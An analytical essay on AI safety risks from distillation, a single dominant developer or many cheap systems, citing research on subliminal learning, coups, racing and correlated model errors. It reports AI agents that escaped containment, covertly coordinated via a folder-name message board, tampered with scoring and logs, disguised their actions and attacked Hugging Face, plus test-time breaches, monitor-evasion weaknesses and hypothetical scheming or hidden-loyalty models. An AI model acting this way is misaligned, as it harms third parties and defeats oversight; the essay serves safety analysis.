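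Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filter may have helped with that, but K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's test because general progress more than made up for whatever the filter removed.

Moonshot's attempt to filter its training data counts against the idea that followers don't care about safety. China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, but a developer has to filter its data before training, so Moonshot must have decided to filter before the ban was proposed.

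### Do the original's values survive copying?

A follower that distills a model to get one that codes well will ask for a lot of code, and those answers contain little about when to refuse. The follower may also delete any refusals it collects because they look like failed answers. The copy can gain many of the original's skills but very little of its caution.

When the answers do include refusals, a student model can learn to refuse too. In their 2023 study of ChatGPT imitations, Gudibande and colleagues found that LLaMA's writing became less toxic as they trained it on more of ChatGPT's answers, because it learned to decline in a similar way. Since imitation copies style better than knowledge, polite refusals may be fairly easy to copy, while recognizing a danger that nobody has mentioned is probably harder. GLM-5.2 tends to refuse malicious wording but not dangerous work, which would fit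 this explanation but could also result from ordinary gaps in safety training.

A follower can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals. NovaSky's mathematics and coding examples might have done this to the Alibaba model that became Sky-T1. If so, it wouldn't matter much that another model wrote the examples, because examples written by people could have the same effect.

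Some differences in values are deliberate. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A developer can distill a leading model's reasoning into a copy, then train the copy to follow the line of the developer's own government. As the Semafor columnist points out, people who download the weights can remove the propaganda as well as the refusals, though most probably won't.

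Values can also pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers, then trained an ordinary copy of the same model on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

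They repeated this with a teacher they had trained to behave badly. A person checking the student's training data for bad content would have seen only numbers, and they had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, helps explain this. Suppose its preference for owls is b, its output on number tasks is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls sets b to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to output 1 on number tasks. Training raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so both end at 0.5. The student has gained half of the teacher's preference for owls from training only on numbers.

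Now suppose a student has a different base model, in which liking for owls is a − b. The same training again takes both weights to 0.5, and the student learns the same outputs, but its liking for owls stays at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If training has changed the teacher only slightly, a small step of training the student to imitate it can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever data the student learns from. In their experiments, traits passed reliably between copies of the same base model but usually not between different base models.

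If a Chinese developer trains its own base model on Claude's answers, the model will therefore probably not pick up Claude's hidden traits this way. That protects it from any hidden flaws in Claude, but it also means the model can learn only those of Claude's good values that are visible in the answers.

Subliminal learning is a bigger concern when a company trains one version of a model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this with R1, using solutions from one intermediate version to train the next, and leading American companies could have the same problem with their own models. If an early version has a hidden flaw, filtering its answers may not keep the flaw out of later versions. The experiments used simple traits and small amounts of extra training, so it is unclear how strong the effect is when a company combines many kinds of data to train a large model.

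### Weaker models and better-known flaws

A model with poor safeguards does less harm if it is less capable. The Semafor columnist thought Chinese open models could not yet do much damage, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some support for this. On ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in turning 41 known Chrome flaws into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did.

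K3 was more worrying than GLM-5.2 in the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 had stopped at step 11. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

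A weaker model can be more useful to a criminal than a better one whose safeguards block most attempts. Suppose the American model succeeds in 70% of attempts when nothing blocks it, but its safeguards block 95% of them. It then succeeds in 3.5% of attempts overall, compared with 10% for K3, and its developer can also close the attacker's account. The blocking rate is invented, and K3's 10% comes from only ten attempts.

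Open weights also let outsiders look for problems. Tse and colleagues say that researchers can check a developer's claims, study how a model works inside and test it with the tools an attacker would have. Z.ai helped write their framework and has an interest in this argument because it publishes open-weight models, but two examples support it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and FAR.AI published its attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro five days after the weights came out.

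A flaw found in an open model remains in the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can update it for every customer at once, while an open model's developer can only publish a new version and hope people switch to it. Outsiders also usually can't see an open model's training data, which makes it harder to work out where a flaw came from.

A well-funded developer isn't necessarily a safe one, either. OpenAI's models tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. Testing whether a model refuses malicious requests wouldn't reveal a tendency to launch attacks that nobody asked for. Tse and colleagues don't list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. The evidence that leaders are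 safer is mainly about refusing misuse and resisting hijackers, so it doesn't show that they are safer in every way.

### What would a fair comparison hold constant?

A comparison of how carefully two developers work should use models of similar ability, because a more capable model may be better at spotting disguised requests and also gives its developer more reason to spend money on safeguards. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 would be a better match for it than the newer American models in CAISI's safeguard tests.

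Testers should also compare models with the same layers of protection. To compare the training, they could run GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss from their weights, with no extra filters on either. To compare the finished products, they could test Z.ai's service against OpenAI's. They should use the same jailbreaks, questions and graders for both models in each comparison, and include some harmless questions to catch models that refuse too much.

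Deciding what the attacker may do is harder. Giving every attacker the same prompts ignores the extra options that open weights provide. A better rule would give each attacker the same skill and budget and allow whatever the release makes possible, including further training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that tests of a released model are a poor guide to its modified versions, because people can remove its safeguards so cheaply. Testers would therefore need to measure the most dangerous version they can make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

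None of this would isolate the effect of copying. To do that, researchers would have to train two students from the same base model, one on a leading model's answers and the other on equally good answers written by people, and then give both the same safety training. If the first student then refused less, lied more or was easier to hijack, copying would be the likely cause.

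## What are the dangers if one system stays far ahead?

If one system stays far ahead, everyone outside its developer depends on the system working as intended and on the people who control it behaving well. Some people still hope that one careful developer stays far ahead, because if no copy ever gets close to the leading system, nobody outside its developer can strip out its safeguards.

### The safety case for one leader

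With one leader, fewer developers have to avoid causing a catastrophe. Suppose each developer of transformative AI has an independent 90% chance of avoiding one, and a single catastrophe is enough to ruin everything. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether falls from 90% with one developer to 59% with five and 12% with 20.

This assumes that nobody can contain another developer's failure. If the other systems can stop 90% of failures before they become catastrophes, the world with five developers is safe 95% of the time, which is better than the world with one. The two worlds are equally safe if the others can stop about 79% of failures. Nobody has a good estimate of the share they could stop. It would be low if failures spread faster than anyone could react, or if all the systems had the same flaw.

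A large lead can also give a company time to be cautious. A company two years ahead could test its system for a year and still finish first. The extra time helps only if the company knows how far ahead it is, wants to use its lead for safety, and has safety problems that a year of work would solve.

A careful leader might improve other companies' practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best from first place, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to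 race to superintelligence, when by Amodei's own account it could set an example from second place. Amodei's argument therefore supports having a careful developer near the front much more than having one so far ahead that few competitors are left to influence.

Finally, regulators would have only one company to inspect, but they would still need the legal power to enter it, enough experts to understand what they found, and some way to stop a company that had become more capable than the government inspecting it. Amodei wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. This would help with the expertise, but governments have to provide the legal power.

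### If the system's goals are wrong

A misaligned system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Developers test for such goals, but a capable system could behave well in tests and badly once it had a real opportunity to pursue them. An equally capable system from another developer might catch it, for example by finding a back door it had left in some code. If the leader is far ahead, only its own copies and earlier versions are good enough to do this.

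Those may be poor checks, because training that gave one copy a bad goal would have given it to all of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes a related problem. By the time AI can automate research, it might also do much of the work behind a company's risk assessments. Readers of those assessments would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

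*The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing to build AGI, argues that developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. It says most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

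Rivals also might not help much. Their systems might have the same flaws as the leader's, since developers train on the same web pages and sometimes on each other's outputs. Those systems might also bargain with the misaligned system instead of exposing it. A weaker system can sometimes check a stronger one, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding it, so a lone leader could use its previous model to monitor its new one. But the previous model probably went through much of the same training, and weaker monitors become less useful as the capability gap grows.

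So a second developer offers some protection but doesn't guarantee it. It helps more if flaws tend to arise by accident in one company's training than if they come from methods that every company uses.

### If a few people control it

A leading system that does exactly what it is told could still be dangerous, depending on who gives the orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have always needed a lot of help, and that soldiers and officials can refuse their orders. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove that check, and the paper describes three ways this could happen.

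The most straightforward danger is a workforce loyal to a few people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top, even when the order is illegal. This doesn't require a secret plan at the start, since a government might automate its army to save money and only later discover that nobody is left to refuse illegal orders.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Someone with access to a system's training could make it serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Tests might miss this if the system acted on its loyalty only in rare situations. If the system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might unknowingly install those successors throughout its army. The experiment in which a model passed on its preference for owls through lists of numbers makes it somewhat more plausible that a loyalty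 could be passed on, though a plan to seize power is much more complicated than a favorite animal.

The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in a government could have systems better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on taking power before outsiders knew the systems existed.

Exclusive access is the danger that depends most on a long lead. A dictator could build a loyal workforce from ordinary open-weight models, but nobody can have exclusive access to abilities that several companies sell. A long lead also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because a government that suspected the leading company's system would have no comparable system to examine it with.

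One reply is that a company doesn't have an army, and even an excellent plan needs someone to enforce it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI company could take over a country soon. It is less reassuring about heads of state, who already command armies, or about a future in which robots do more of the physical work.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the paper, thinks that an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily have people watching it. Understanding this might deter a plotter, but plotters who didn't understand it would expose everyone else to the dangers of both a coup and an AI takeover. The commenter adds that if the coup worked and the AI handed power to the plotters, this would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

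The paper's proposed defenses include training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry should be able to show that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe.

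Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't. It used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive its complete risk reports. In July 2026 it changed the requirement to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal cuts. A growing company has good security reasons to do this, but it means fewer people would be in a position to notice a problem and object.

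### If rivals act first

Other countries may try to stop a leader before it can use its power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state expecting a rival to gain permanent dominance would try to prevent it. The state could start by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, and eventually attack data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage and attack could deter any country from trying to dominate the others.

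A simple model shows when a rival would attack. Let q be the chance that the leader's advantage becomes decisive, L the rival's loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if:

s × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 10 and sabotage works half the time. The rival attacks once it thinks q is above 20%. If the leader could convince the rival that its loss would be only 30, the rival wouldn't attack until q reached about 67%. A growing lead raises q, so an attack becomes more tempting just as the leader gets close to being safe from its competitors.

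Deterrence has some serious problems. Rivals have to know when the leader is getting close. Satellites can show them a large data center but not a better algorithm, so they might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also delay the leader by only a few months, and it encourages the leader to hide its next project. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers could start a war worse than losing the AI race. A frightened government could still try sabotage or bombing, so these problems are a stronger argument against relying on deterrence than against the prediction that rivals will interfere.

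*The Hopium Wars* quotes an earlier proposal by Amodei for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, use that lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. In the model, sharing the benefits lowers L, but military superiority raises it. A rival might also doubt the offer, because a coalition that nobody can challenge could stop sharing at any time.

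The essay calls this a "suicide race". It argues that the plan virtually guarantees China will race too, that both sides will then neglect safety, and that both will lose if either builds an AGI it can't control. The argument depends heavily on how likely they are to lose control. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, people who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than uncontrolled AI will find the coalition's plan more attractive. By November 2026 Amodei was calling for cooperation with China on safety, though he still wanted to keep American export controls.

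### Are leading developers careful?

The case for a single leader depends on the leader being careful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI later let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate the agents' behavior.

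OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for installing software. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents on the service. One of them set up a message board there by creating folders whose names were the messages.

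Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that proves an agent has broken into its target. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to replace the targets, change the logs or tamper with the scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

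This bears on whether a lone leader could use copies of its system to watch one another. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined anyway. These agents shared an interest in cheating, so a copy whose only job was to report cheating might behave differently. But some agents also learned to disguise their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small successful fakes.

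OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring safety testing only before release would not have covered it. A leader that stays far ahead by keeping its best systems private would have many more models like this one.

Other leading developers besides OpenAI have had problems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during badly configured tests going back to April. Google and Meta also disclosed breaches. These companies have plenty of money and many of the world's best researchers, but they still made basic mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to systems it shouldn't have been able to reach.

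OpenAI's later actions are more encouraging. It gave the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice, first to answer their questions and let them run more experiments, and then to give them more complete data. It paused training of its most capable models after another model gained limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

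Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on releases protects the public from misuse by a new model's users, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model that only OpenAI was using.

The investigation also gives some idea of what inspecting one company involves. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there were so many long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any important removals. They admit that in some decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand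 by their conclusions. In October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

All of these developers had competitors, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence of how a developer without any would behave. Without competitors, OpenAI might have taken longer to set up its tests properly. It might also have been less open about the results, because customers angry about an attack could not have switched to another developer. Hugging Face defended itself partly with open-weight models from other developers, which might be of little use against a system years ahead of them.

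### Why a lead of months may buy little safety

A company can use its lead to be cautious only if it believes it is ahead. Suppose it estimates that it is six months ahead and wants to be 95% sure of staying in front. If the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one month, the company can spend about 4.4 months on safety. If the standard deviation is three months, it can spend only about one month. Rivals keep their best models private, so the larger uncertainty is probably more realistic.

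Anthropic's promise to pause shows how fear of competitors can change a company's plans. Its 2023 policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

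In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a dangerous level, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that said security against the most capable state hackers wasn't currently possible. It also worried that if a careful company paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The July version of the policy says that such a situation hasn't happened yet, but is likely enough to prepare for.

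That version promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model roughly counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the rate of AI progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

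The most worrying case falls between these two, when a competitor is close and its safety measures are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was only narrowly ahead of its main rivals, so Anthropic would struggle to show clearly that none of them was about to match it.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for leading people to think the promise was firmer.

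Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for a company with close competitors, since a pause by only one of them may achieve little. Its November pause shows that it will sometimes accept a disadvantage anyway. But any leader that thinks a rival is close can use the same reasoning, even if it is wrong about the rival. A leader years ahead would find it easier to meet the conditions for a delay, but nobody could force it to keep its commitment. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and a company with no rivals would have less reason to worry that another revision would lose it customers or recruits.

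## What are the dangers if cheap systems are everywhere?

If cheap copies of transformative AI are everywhere, people have to trust thousands of operators they don't know instead of a single company. One careless or malicious operator might be enough to cause a disaster.

Suppose each operator has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. With N operators, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 3% with three operators, 63% with a hundred and more than 99.9% with a thousand.

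In practice, some operators are more dangerous than others. If 90 of the hundred each had a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster and the other ten each had a 9.91% chance, the average would still be 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster would hardly change, at 65%. Stopping those ten would cut it to less than 1%, so finding them matters much more than reducing the number of operators. They would be hard to find, because nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded an open model.

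Many cheap systems may also be too weak to cause a disaster. If only ten of the hundred operators have a system capable of causing one, the chance of a disaster falls to about 10%. This protection doesn't last for a task of fixed difficulty, such as making a known pathogen, because cheap systems eventually become good enough to help with it.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose all hundred operators run the same model, and the only danger is a shared flaw with a 1% chance of appearing each year. The chance of any failure in a year is then 1%, compared with 63% if each system failed independently at that rate. But when the shared flaw appears, all hundred systems fail at once, whereas independent systems have only about a 0.3% chance of five or more failures in a year. A shared flaw is therefore safer than independent ones if a single failure would be fatal, and more dangerous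 if people could recover from a few failures but not from a hundred.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out and some people would use it. He calls people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in ten million would blow up a city given the chance, a weapon that only 50 leaders control is fairly safe from such people,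 but about 100 people would use one that was available to a billion.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The world is vulnerable now because states can't reliably stop every individual from doing harm, countries can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary widely.

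The damage from a single attack matters as much as how easy it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. So whether cheap AI creates this danger depends less on how many people have it than on whether it makes at least one attack on that scale moderately easy.

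Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable. Hanson replied in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people in technology think small groups can do more and more damage, but he had yet to see a data series that shows this for any weapon. He is right to ask for one, but a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might arrive without a trend leading up to it. The lack of a trend is therefore only modestly reassuring.

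Bostrom's remedies are also dangerous. He thinks protecting the world from the worst inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone, which would give whoever ran it enormous power. Someone who prefers many cheap systems because they fear a single ruler would have little reason to accept that.

### When everyone means well

Disasters can happen even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging the action. It happens if the most optimistic member favors it, even if everyone else correctly thinks it is a bad idea.

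If each of N people independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action is good. With four people, there is about a 50% chance that someone goes ahead. If the action is much worse, with a value of −3, each person has only a 0.13% chance of thinking it is good, but among a thousand people the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 74%.

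Publishing a model's weights fits the unilateralist's curse well, because one release is enough and nobody can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* notes that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. The curse can also arise when someone refuses to cooperate. If a dozen developers agree to hold back dangerous models, one of them can undermine the agreement by leaving it.

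Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people be more cautious when more others could act. In their model, when both estimation errors and true values have a standard deviation of 1, each member of a pair should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. Members could also share what they know or defer to the group.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record doesn't support this principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit this. People who defied the majority have often been right. This record is a good reason not to make researchers ask everyone's permission before they publish an ordinary model. It is much weaker evidence about a model that could help kill millions, because few individuals in history could have made that kind of mistake.

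### Why rivals take more risks

Competition can also make each developer more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

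A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the winner. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to another team is worth s × e. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

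s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety they choose, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

The results differ when the teams know more. These figures come from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. A higher μ means that skill matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less.

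| What the teams know | μ | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | Chance of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

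When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a team that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If copying shrinks the lead, the leading team would therefore be less careful.

Yet in the model the first team takes the whole prize. If copies appear within months, being first is worth less, and developers have less reason to cut corners. The model also ends when the first AI appears, so it applies more to several developers near the front than to thousands of people running copies afterward.

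### Failures with no single culprit

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that nobody chooses. AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and a company might use it to raise profits on paper rather than do anything useful. Each system seems successful to its owner, but people gradually lose the ability to steer society toward what they care about.

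He also describes a sudden version, in which some systems have learned to seek influence because it helped them do well in training. They behave well while people can still correct them. Then a war or natural disaster causes some of them to fail, and those failures set off others faster than anyone can respond.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies gradually automate their management to avoid losing business to competitors that do. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another, and their dealings become too fast and complicated for people to supervise. They use up resources that people need to survive. Replacing any one company wouldn't help, because competition would push its replacement to do the same. Bostrom's classification includes this kind of danger too. His example is a much worse version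 of global warming, in which huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

Critch's story is convincing about competition but less so about the ending. The companies' owners would presumably object to running out of drinkable water, and an AI system that did what its owner wanted should warn them. They could then ask governments for rules that bind every company, as polluting industries sometimes have. So the story only works if the AI systems don't serve their owners well or governments can't agree on rules. Both are plausible, and countries have been slow to agree on climate change, for example. Rules would be harder to write for a hundred thousand operators in different countries than for five companies.

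### Many systems, the same mistakes

People who want many systems often hope the systems will check one another. This works only if the systems make different mistakes, and there is good evidence that today's models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. On a second set, which 349 models answered, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the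 same trend. The trend is worrying because transformative AI would be much more capable than any of these models.

Similarity between models makes voting among them less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the correct answer, but wrong answers won the vote on many of those questions.

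Forecasts show how little extra models can add. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

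n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.77 between them, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred models to only 1.3. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 4.8.

Sometimes every model fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several open models. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong (5.2%). That is more than twice the rate Chen would expect from how often pairs of models fail together, so testing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

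Some of this agreement would happen without any copying, because hard questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions are chosen and on what counts as chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of problems. But if a tenth of the problems are too hard for both models and they solve the rest, they will agree on every problem.

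Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models shared more mistakes than chance would predict, even after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. They measured how differently two models write by compressing the models' answers together, since a file of two similar texts shrinks more than a file of two different ones. After some corrections, the excess of shared mistakes was about half as large among the pairs that wrote most differently. Choosing models that differ in this way might therefore give better checks than choosing models from different companies.

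How much distillation contributes is less clear. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, compared students trained with and without a teacher. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the student trained without one. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, so a follower still has a good reason to use it. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that when a teacher makes more mistakes, its students can come to agree with it much more on wrong answers than on right ones.

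A follower could train on several teachers, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that this may add little variety because leading models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. A shared parent also isn't always the main cause of similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, but the errors of models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than those of other models. The models may have learned these errors from the same web pages.

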